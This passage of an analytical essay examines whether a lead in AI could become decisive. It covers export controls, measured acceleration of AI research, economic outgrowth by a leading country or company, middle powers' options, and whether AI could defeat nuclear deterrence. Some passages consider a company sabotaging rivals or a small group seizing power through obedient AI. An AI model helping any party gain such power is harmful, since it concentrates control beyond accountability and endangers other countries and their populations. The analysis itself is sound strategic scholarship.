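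The effect of the controls is hard to measure, because nobody can observe how far China would have got without them. They may have slowed Chinese laboratories while giving them a stronger reason to develop their own chips. They probably slow copying less than research, since a follower that already knows what works needs fewer experiments.

Secrecy also protects a lead. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the removed information "could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping a whole model secret is even more effective, because rivals can't distil it or learn what it can do, but the company gives up the income from selling it.

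### Why the same gap could mean more

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay and Cotra's June 2026 essay both argue that a lead of a few months becomes more powerful when progress speeds up. If capability grows by a factor of g each year, a leader t years ahead has g^t times the follower's capability.

| Growth in capability per year | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
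| Hundredfold | 1.5 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Thousandfold | 1.8 times | 5.6 times | 32 times |

If AI improves a thousandfold a year, a one-month lead is worth as much as a three-month lead when AI improves tenfold a year. Cotra thinks that if a company is a few months ahead when AI matches humans at AI research, there is a good chance it will quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. How likely this is depends on how much AI then speeds up its own development.

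The follower also speeds up, but later. If it takes the same path three months behind, the gap in capability will last only as long as the fast progress does. Suppose the leader improves a thousandfold in a year and then hits a limit. For most of that year it has 5.6 times the follower's capability, but three months after the leader stops improving, the two are level. The lead would be decisive only if the leader used it before then, for example to disable the follower's programme or to find a way past the limit.

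The calendar gap could also change. In a later correction, Kokotajlo pointed out that a lead measured in time shrinks if the follower benefits from the leader's discoveries. But discoveries may not spread faster when research speeds up. Publishing a paper, hiring a researcher and waiting for a rival to release a model all take weeks or months. If AI made research ten times faster while these steps took as long as they do now, a follower would be copying ideas that the leader had long since replaced.

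Having 5.6 times the capability also does not mean having 5.6 times the power. In these calculations, capability usually means something like effective compute, the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. No one knows how much an advantage in effective compute improves a country's chances in a conflict, just as no one has a good estimate of m in the contest formulas.

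### Is progress speeding up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

METR studied Anthropic in more detail, examining data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026) summarises the study's limitations in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending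 on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work.

The unreleased models are important to this result because, from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the unreleased models enough to rule out that explanation. dprkay finds that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fits the same data quite well.

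OpenAI's results show a much sharper change in the pace of progress in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. OpenAI tested 13 models on a sample of its own code and published the logarithm of their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), this figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, a three-month lead in pretraining gives a model the same advantage as a 21-month lead at the old rate.

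That comparison almost certainly exaggerates how much AI as a whole has sped up, because OpenAI's earlier pretraining was unusually slow. Mowshowitz points out that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more useful. The improvement came mostly from training after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that perplexity doesn't measure this stage.

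The recent improvement may also be a one-time catch-up. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026 and then benefited from all the research and compute it had accumulated in the meantime. If so, the rate of improvement should fall again once OpenAI has used up what it accumulated.

Broader indexes of capability show no similar break in 2026. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports a hypothesis from METR's researchers that models differ in how well they use longer answers, so better prediction doesn't always lead to better results. The evidence as a whole makes a doubling at Anthropic plausible but doesn't support a sevenfold acceleration across the industry.

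### The bottlenecks

Even doubling the speed of progress may have required a huge amount of help from AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to the labour required. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods, so doubling overall progress without extra compute means finding better methods two to three times as fast. Finding methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, speed rises with the square root of labour, so the laboratory needs four to nine times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that it needs ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

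Self-reports like these are weak evidence. Earlier surveys gave figures of around two and four times, and METR (2026) notes that the reports behind both recommended great caution. But if Cotra's calculation is about right, tenfold labour yields only twofold progress, so compute for experiments is already a serious bottleneck. METR nevertheless found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version.

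A shortage of compute would slow the leader, but it could slow the follower even more. Under Cotra's assumption, a laboratory with as much labour as its rival but only a fifth of its compute would find new methods about 45 percent as fast. If AI makes research labour abundant for everyone, compute may determine who stays ahead, which would make export controls more important than they are today.

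### Are leads in AI durable?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that governments shouldn't give up safety rules to gain a lead that will soon disappear. It cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. Those figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, which used ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Like Elo ratings in chess, these ratings have no natural zero, so it isn't clear what a difference of two percent means.

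The gap has also not closed completely. Stanford put it at 2.7 percent in March 2026, and no Chinese model led Epoch's index from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese companies usually match a given American model within months, but by then the Americans have a better one. The article is therefore right that a country can't expect to keep a particular capability to itself for long, but that doesn't mean the country will lose its overall lead.

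When progress speeds up, the gap in months has to shrink in proportion for the gap in capability to stay the same. If the whole American industry doubled its pace, China would have to cut a six-month lag to three months to avoid falling further behind in capability. A lag that stayed at six months or grew would support Kokotajlo and Cotra, while one that fell below three months would support *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The figures for 2026 are mixed. The lag of open-weight models grew from three months to four, while the gap reported by Bloomberg Intelligence narrowed.

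Restrictions on distillation offer another test of how much China's progress depends on copying. If American companies blocked distillation and Chinese models kept pace, that progress would depend less on copying than the House chairmen believe, and secrecy would do little to preserve the American lead. Longer delays before release would provide similar evidence, because a Chinese laboratory that matched an American model before its release could not have learned from its answers.

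It is also unclear whether followers get the same boost from AI that Anthropic does. METR's evidence about the causes comes only from Anthropic, which uses internal models that its rivals can't buy. If a lab working mainly with open-weight models also doubled its pace within a few months, that would suggest the acceleration is spreading along with the technology.

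## Could the leader outgrow everyone else, and what would be left to the rest?

A country that kept its lead in AI long enough to automate most work might be able to dominate the world through economic growth alone, without threatening anyone. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought asks whether this could happen, setting aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

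### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative size never changes. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and if both keep doubling every 30 years, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects AGI and capable robots to change this pattern. Today a country with extra income can buy more machines, but it can't manufacture more workers. If AI could do any job, the country could spend the income on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more income to spend on still more of them. He represents this with the equation

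Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is an economy's output at the start, t is the time in years and k is a constant. An economy that follows this equation grows at a rate of kY, so every time it doubles in size, its growth rate doubles too.

Suppose two economies start with sizes of 2 and 1, k is 0.01, and they neither trade nor copy each other.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
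|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2% | 51 |

In year 50 the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can only describe the period before growth meets physical limits.

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger, 50 years later. A fixed delay matters more as growth accelerates, just as a three-month lead in AI matters more when progress speeds up. In Davidson's example, which starts from a smaller gap, one economy is 50 percent larger than another and both grow at 3 percent a year, so the larger is about 14 years ahead. If both then follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, 14 years amounts to seven doublings, and the larger economy is 128 times the size of the smaller.

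Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. His argument depends on output doubling at least every couple of years. No large economy has grown that fast, but he thinks technology could eventually allow output to double in weeks.

### Trade, supply chains and breakaway blocs

Countries that trade with one another can grow like a single larger economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the other countries traded freely among themselves, they would form an economy three times as large and outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. A country with less than half couldn't easily bargain for a larger share, because its share would shrink towards zero if the others stopped trading with it.

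AI could raise the United States' share of world output above half. Britain's share rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce about 72 percent of the total. The same increase in China's ratio would give it two-thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries and ended far short of half, so it is weak evidence that any country could pass that mark.

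A bloc of countries could start above the threshold. By Davidson's rough figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 percent of world output. With so thin a majority, the bloc would take a long time to pull far ahead. If it and the rest of the world both followed his equation, the bloc would have to grow about fiftyfold before it was twice as large as the rest. If Canada left, the bloc would lose its majority.

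A leader that stopped trading would also lose essential supplies. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson replies that the loss might not last. If ending trade cut everyone's output to a third, a leader that produced more than half of the total would still do so, and with output doubling at least once a year, it would soon recover. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawing to get a deal that let it keep pulling ahead.

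That reply depends on both sides losing about the same share of their output. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of its output while the others lost half of theirs, the two sides would produce the same amount.

A bloc might also hesitate because of the precedent it would set. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, could hold the bloc together. A single country would have less to fear, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

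### Diffusion and secrecy

Davidson considers the spread of technology to rivals the strongest objection to the idea that a leader could outgrow everyone else. A determined leader could accept the losses from leaving world trade, but technology spreads unless somebody prevents it, and the leader's own companies profit from spreading it.

AGI would give the United States abundant intellectual work, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials would still be elsewhere. American companies would therefore earn the most by selling AI abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to use existing German factories to build better robots. If several American companies competed for this business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. Each generation of robots would help build the next in Germany, and the industry would grow outside the United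 States.

Each of these sales makes the American seller richer, but it also teaches foreigners about the technology and so reduces America's future share of world output. The seller has no reason to care about that share. To outgrow the world, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies and many of its citizens wanted, including sales to other democracies. Davidson can imagine it doing so if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports into a wider effort to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy.

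Kokotajlo, whose 2019 essay argued that secrecy could make a lead decisive, thought secrets would be easier to keep than Davidson did. Once AIs do the research, hardly any humans need to know the important results, so there are few people to bribe, hire away or recruit as spies. The leader would find it much easier to stop its AIs from leaking than to silence a whole industry. Its better AI would also help it resist cyberattacks. All of this assumes the AIs do what the leader wants.

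Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but thought companies give away more by selling and publishing than they lose to spies. Kokotajlo answered that people working at human speed could not copy a product before the leader had made it obsolete. By the end of the exchange, Davidson found it plausible that Germany would copy too slowly if its AI were six months behind. But he expected Germany's AI to become about as good as the leader's once rapid software progress ran out, perhaps years before the leader finished building its new industry. So they disagree mainly about how fast an economy can build factories and robots, and nobody has evidence about that at the speeds they are discussing.

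### Resources that nobody owns

A leader could also increase its share by taking things that nobody controls yet. Davidson mentions the high seas and patents, but the largest unclaimed resources are in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

This might not make a leader dominant if it wasn't already. A country with 60 percent of world output might capture only 60 percent of the new resources, which would leave its share unchanged. It would do better if the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

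However, space could make an existing lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90 percent of world output because its technology is far ahead. As it approaches the limits of what technology can do, its progress slows and other countries' technology catches up. But if it has taken 90 percent of the solar system's resources by then, the others still have only a tenth of the energy and materials.

This route is harder to reconcile with Davidson's idea of gaining dominance without breaking international norms. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, though lawyers disagree about whether it also forbids them from extracting and keeping resources there.

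### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating AI research before its competitors and then buying most of the world's compute, by lobbying for favourable rules, or by sabotaging rivals. While the monopoly lasted, the company would control nearly all of the world's high-quality intellectual work.

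It would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of it, far more than any company could buy. So the company would have to build equipment that could rapidly make more of itself. If it had nine months before a competitor caught up, started with $1 trillion of equipment and doubled that every month, it would end up with $512 trillion.

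Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI arrived. At that rate, the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months. He later decided that the calculation should start after AI had improved itself as far as it quickly could, which makes very fast doubling more plausible. The result also depends on how long the monopoly lasts. If it lasted two years instead of nine months, the company could succeed by doubling its equipment about every 12 weeks.

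A company has one advantage over a country in that its managers can refuse any sale that would help rivals catch up. But it would need to get through this period without intervention from its own government, which would have strong reasons to step in, since anyone with that much industry could also make weapons.

### Countries that cannot reach the frontier

Most countries have no prospect of outgrowing their rivals. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) describes middle powers such as France, India and the United Kingdom as having capable governments and large economies but lacking the capital, energy and compute to build frontier models alone. The United States and China have most of the world's compute and employ 70 percent of its top machine-learning researchers. Middle powers would suffer from AI-assisted cybercrime and job losses whether or not they shared in AI's gains.

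They would also depend on foreign AI, which can't be stockpiled like oil or ammunition. A country can use a hosted model only while someone else's data centre keeps running it. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Segal warns that AI companies could also cut off weaker states on their own initiative, for instance in a dispute over taxes or content moderation.

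A middle power that kept its access might still become much richer, as Anton Leicht accepted when the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him later that month. He is more worried about relative decline. If Europe depended on American AI and the United States could replace almost anything it bought from Europe, the United States could threaten to end the relationship because it would lose little by doing so. It might then ask for a military base, a natural resource or land, and European governments would have little power to refuse.

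### Buying access

The simplest strategy is to remain a good customer. Britain has aligned itself closely with the American AI industry, while Malaysia courts investment from both the United States and China. Winter-Levy and Leicht think playing the two against each other works only as long as the world doesn't split into separate blocs.

Some countries are building data centres to run foreign models on their own soil. This gives them more control over their data but doesn't end their dependence. A model falls behind without updates from its developer, and the chips eventually need replacing.

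Leicht prefers a deal that trades compute for access. American AI companies are short of computing capacity, and a large data centre usually takes them 18 to 24 months to build. A country that could provide a gigawatt of capacity in one to two years could ask for access to every model the companies sell on the American market in return. He would make the agreement with the companies, because governments tend to bring in unrelated disputes. In December 2025, for example, the United States reportedly suspended a technology agreement with Britain over food safety standards. An American company with billions of dollars of equipment abroad would also have a reason to lobby against restrictions on the host country.

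This arrangement would protect a country from commercial discrimination better than from a security crisis. Leicht points out that the June suspension wouldn't have breached such an agreement, because Americans lost access too. No deal in place at the time of the interview included the guarantee he proposes. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has come closest. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, says the country traded the hope of full technological independence for privileged access to American AI, and did so from a position of strength. But Leicht thinks the UAE could ask for little, because persuading Washington to allow the chip exports was hard enough.

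A middle power could instead rely on open-weight models, which nobody can switch off once it has downloaded them. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) argues that only the United States and China are racing to the frontier, and that everyone else can get AI good enough for their strategic needs without building the best models. It attributes this to a "rubber-band dynamic", in which open models repeatedly catch up with the frontier within months.

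Leicht expects the gap to widen, because the leading companies can use their best models to build better ones while stopping competitors from using those models for AI research. Chinese officials were also considering limits on foreigners' access to some advanced Chinese AI, according to a Reuters report cited in Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War*. Späth also describes the rubber band as holding only for now.

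### Holding a bottleneck

A country has more bargaining power if it supplies something the leader can't do without. The clearest case is the Netherlands, because every maker of advanced chips needs machines and continuing support from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States couldn't quickly build its own. South Korea has a similar position in the high-speed memory that AI chips use. Winter-Levy and Leicht contrast these products with training data, which may stop giving its supplier leverage once someone has bought or copied it.

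Even ASML's position has limits. Brookings notes that American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, which gives Washington leverage over ASML. Kokotajlo suggested that a leader with very capable AI could outbid ASML for its suppliers' parts and build its own machines within six months. Davidson thought this would take the leader many months, and that ASML could meanwhile wait for the second-best AI developer to catch up and work with it instead. If the leader is only six months ahead, a six-month delay could give rivals time to catch up.

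Brookings advises middle powers against openly using such a position to apply pressure, because that would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. But Leicht thinks they would have to threaten to limit supplies if they wanted American chips for a frontier model of their own.

### Pooling resources

Leicht estimates that a coalition of democracies could build a frontier model for about $500 billion over four years. Five American technology companies would spend more than five times as much in that time at their 2026 rate, which Brookings puts at over $700 billion a year. Together, governments in Europe, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia could afford the project. But they would need around three million of Nvidia's advanced chips, and American coding agents to help build the model. The United States could withhold both. Leicht thinks each six months of delay would add at least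 $100 billion to the cost.

He doesn't expect it to happen. Finance ministries would have to fund a speculative project with no clear way to earn the money back. Britain, Japan and South Korea, which would bring some of the most useful skills and industries, also have the most to lose by damaging their relations with Washington.

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the same problem for a looser alliance built on open models and shared purchasing. The United States might regard such an alliance as a threat and offer individual countries separate deals to keep them out. There is already some evidence of this attitude. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, stating that signatories couldn't also belong to "duplicative initiatives"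 whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had sent the letter.

These difficulties also weaken one objection to Davidson's argument. A leader needs half of world output only if everyone else trades as a single bloc, and it might need less if it could prevent that.

Brookings proposes a more modest form of pooling, in which countries would share large training runs, data centres and testing, but each would control how it used the results. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and industry, shows how far this approach is from independence. Its planned cluster would use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, roughly 1% of the number in Leicht's project, though of a newer type.

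### Specialising in physical production

When AI designs a new medicine or robot, someone still has to test and make it. Leicht imagines a factory connected to a frontier model. The model proposes a better component, the factory makes it, and sensors record how well it works so the model can improve the design. He thinks such a factory may be almost as hard to build as the model. Germany, Japan and South Korea have many of the necessary skills, which fits Davidson's expectation that much of the new industry would grow outside the United States.

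These countries could lose the opportunity by selling their companies too early. An owner who thinks a robotics firm is worth a few hundred million dollars may accept a few billion from an American buyer, even though the firm could be worth far more once AI can run its production. Leicht therefore wants governments to screen foreign purchases. He also wants them to help factories install sensors, train workers to change processes quickly and share production data with AI developers. Otherwise, the Americans may find it easier to rebuild the industry at home.

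China is a stronger competitor here than the United States. It accounted for 54 percent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 and had about two million in operation, roughly four and a half times as many as Japan. Brookings advises middle powers not to compete on price, and to concentrate on hospitals, power grids, ports and other systems where customers might reject Chinese equipment regardless of price. Those systems are a much smaller market than manufacturing as a whole.

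The rest might also be left with work that people prefer other people to do, such as tourism, but Leicht notes that tourism rarely makes up more than a tenth of the economy, even in countries famous for it.

### Does adoption matter more than being first?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that both great powers worry too much about who invents a technology. Ding (2024), in *The Innovation Fallacy*, claims that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that used new technologies across the whole economy. (Ding calls this diffusion, but he means the spread of a technology within a country, which the RAND model calls deployment.)

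Ding's best example is the United States between 1870 and 1914. It used machine tools in almost every branch of industry and overtook Britain in productivity, even though it didn't make the world's most sophisticated machinery. By 1907 American factories had more than twice as much machine power per worker as British or German ones. Ding gives much of the credit to technical schools that trained large numbers of competent engineers, and to common standards for parts such as screw threads.

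On this view, the United States had an advantage over China in 2024 that had little to do with frontier models. China ranked 83rd on an index of access to information technology, 67 places behind the United States. It had 29 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 in the United States. These are indirect measures, since a university can employ an AI researcher without training many engineers. In an interview with the South China Morning Post, republished in *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding calls the competition a "diffusion marathon" that will last for decades.

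If he is right, middle powers are in a much better position. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Segal reports that middle powers hope adoption will matter at least as much as innovation, but he adds that they may never catch up if advanced models greatly speed up AI development.

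The history supports Ding, as does Comin and Mestieri's finding that poor countries fell behind in using technologies even as they acquired them. But AI differs from machine tools in two ways that limit the comparison. The United States could keep using machine tools without Britain's consent, whereas a country that reorganises its economy around a hosted model can lose access to it overnight. Machine tools also had to spread through many industries before they made a country much richer. AI can do one very valuable job, improving AI, inside a single company, even if hardly anyone else has copied what that company does.

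The disagreement between Ding and Davidson therefore depends partly on how long it takes to turn a discovery into products. Leicht gives the example of a new material that Americans discover a few months before Europeans. If both take 24 months to bring a product to market, the delay hardly matters. If automated factories cut that to one month, a three-month delay would leave the Europeans three generations of products behind.

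## Would an AI lead be enough to dominate nuclear-armed rivals?

A nuclear-armed country whose products are several generations behind its rival's can still destroy the rival's largest cities. To control such a country by force, the leading country would have to prevent nuclear retaliation or be willing to suffer it. The nearest precedent is the period after the Second World War when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

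### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. The Americans had very few bombs for most of that period. The table shows the declassified count from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* and the higher count from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
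|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The early bombs were also hard to use. Assembling one took about 39 people more than two days, and in 1948 the air force had only around 30 bombers that could carry one.

American officials hoped their nuclear monopoly would make the Soviet Union more cooperative even if they never threatened to use the bomb. At a meeting of the wartime allies in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded little. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and give up its own weapons once controls were working, but the Soviet Union refused. It then created satellite states in Eastern Europe and, in 1948, blockaded Berlin. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for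 Cold War Defense* lists both among the shocks that led to a full review of American strategy.

President Truman responded to the Berlin blockade partly by sending bombers to Britain. They were the same type that had attacked Hiroshima, but these planes could not carry atomic bombs. The Western allies sustained the city mainly by flying in supplies. The American atomic monopoly may still have had some effect, since Soviet forces never shot down the supply planes, an act that could have started a war.

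Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had its own atomic bomb. The military historian Gentile says the idea was widespread, but leaders often advocated it cryptically because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. An attack might also have failed. The Harmon report, a secret military study from May 1949, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of the country's industrial capacity without making it surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun Western Europe. *NSC 68* (1950), a secret review of American strategy by the National Security Council, rejected preventive war on both moral and practical grounds.

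The Soviet nuclear test in 1949 ended the American monopoly far sooner than Washington had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. The CIA had considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Spies had helped the Soviet program by passing the American design to its scientists.

The United States lost its nuclear monopoly at about the time it had enough bombs to fight a major war. Its lead in numbers kept growing after that, and by 1952 it had 841 bombs, but the lead was worth less once the Soviet Union could strike back.

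Dominating rivals would be harder now than during the American atomic monopoly that began in 1945, because Russia and China already have nuclear weapons that can reach American cities, whereas the Soviet Union could retaliate only with its army in Europe. But advanced AI might design better weapons and run the factories that make them, which an atomic bomb can't do, so its owner could get from a discovery to a usable force much faster than the United States did. The American government had little wish to conquer the Soviet Union, so its restraint is weak evidence about what a more ambitious government could have achieved.

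### The case that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known argument that an AI lead could be enough to dominate nuclear-armed rivals, in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human, working day and night on military technology. He expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

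Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but he thinks the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers and over 3,000 tanks. If AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, each year of lead would equal ten years of ordinary progress, so he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's.

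He thinks this advantage would probably let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Better sensors might find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, and automated factories might build enough interceptors to stop any missiles that survived.

Aschenbrenner also considers it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be enough if AI improved itself very rapidly. This argument depends on the first superintelligent systems doing something decisive, such as disabling a rival's military by hacking it, before anyone has built much new equipment. The Gulf War comparison isn't enough to show that a lead that short would suffice, because three months would equal 20 years only if military technology made 80 years of progress in one year.

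In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, compared a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors who overwhelmed the Aztecs. The conquistadors also had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox killed many of their opponents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written of an "eternal 1991" in which democracies stay permanently ahead. In 2026 he argued that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026) replies in *The Race to What?* that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances should count for so little.

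The United States won the Gulf War but did not come to dominate Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for 12 years after his defeat, and when the United States did overthrow him in 2003, it spent years fighting insurgents. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues more generally that even "wonder-weapons" would not remove the limits on turning military strength into the political results a state wants.

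Once the United States was clearly going to win, Aschenbrenner would have it offer China a deal rather than conquer anyone. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share AI's peaceful benefits in return for limits on dangerous AI. He compares this to US leadership of the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. But the offer the United States made while it had a nuclear monopoly failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and its own reasons to want fewer nuclear states.

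### Why an attack would have to be almost perfect

The political scientist James Fearon gives the fullest reply to arguments like Aschenbrenner's in a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. It has kept building them despite the huge American advantage in warheads, soldiers and money.

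Fearon compares past wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. In his comparison, a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Kim Jong Un, for example, probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

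AI would change this only if it allowed the leader to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a surprise attack or build a nearly perfect defence. To see how demanding this is, suppose the rival has 200 nuclear weapons and the leader has the same chance of stopping each one, independently of the others.

| Weapons destroyed before launch | Survivors intercepted | Chance that at least one gets through |
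|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 87% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% |
| 99% | 90% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 2% |

The table supports Aschenbrenner in one respect, because a good attack and a good defence work far better together than either does alone. But a leader that destroyed 99 percent of a rival's weapons and intercepted 90 percent of the rest would still have nearly a one-in-five chance of losing a city.

The leader would also have no good way of knowing whether its attack would destroy 99 percent of the rival's weapons or 99.9. It could test a sensor or an interceptor, but it could not rehearse the whole attack against the rival's real forces. AI might produce better simulations, but nobody would have data from earlier attacks to check them against. Failures would probably be correlated. If the rival used decoys to fool the leader's sensors, many weapons might survive together. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations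 in ASI Deterrence* concludes that even superintelligence would struggle to neutralise an arsenal and that dozens of warheads could remain usable.

The rival would adapt too. It could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. It could also make some decisions at random, since no intelligence can predict a coin toss it can't observe. Fearon points to Russia, which began developing new delivery systems partly because it was worried about American missile defence, even though that defence could not have stopped a large Russian attack.

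One risk in this debate is that each side can always imagine another move. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything that physics allows, it can defeat every countermeasure, and there is nothing left to analyse. He accepts that highly effective mind control over a rival's leaders and officers would end nuclear deterrence, but adds that nuclear weapons might not be the main problem then.

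The more useful disagreement is about how quickly each side could act. Fearon's argument is strongest if the follower sees the danger coming and has years to respond. Disconnecting a command system might take months, but building a new class of submarine can take more than a decade. If the leader's military technology advanced ten years for every calendar year, the follower's new submarines might be obsolete before they were finished. But the leader would also need time to build its sensors and interceptors, train people or robots to use them and reorganise its military. Fearon thinks these delays would matter a great deal, as they did for the United States between 1945 and 1949. He also warns that the follower's efforts to protect its forces could themselves be costly and dangerous.

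LawAI argues that whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than who develops it first. That is right for the great powers, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A leader that could never safely invade Russia or China might still overpower most non-nuclear countries, unless a nuclear-armed ally was willing to risk its own cities to defend them.

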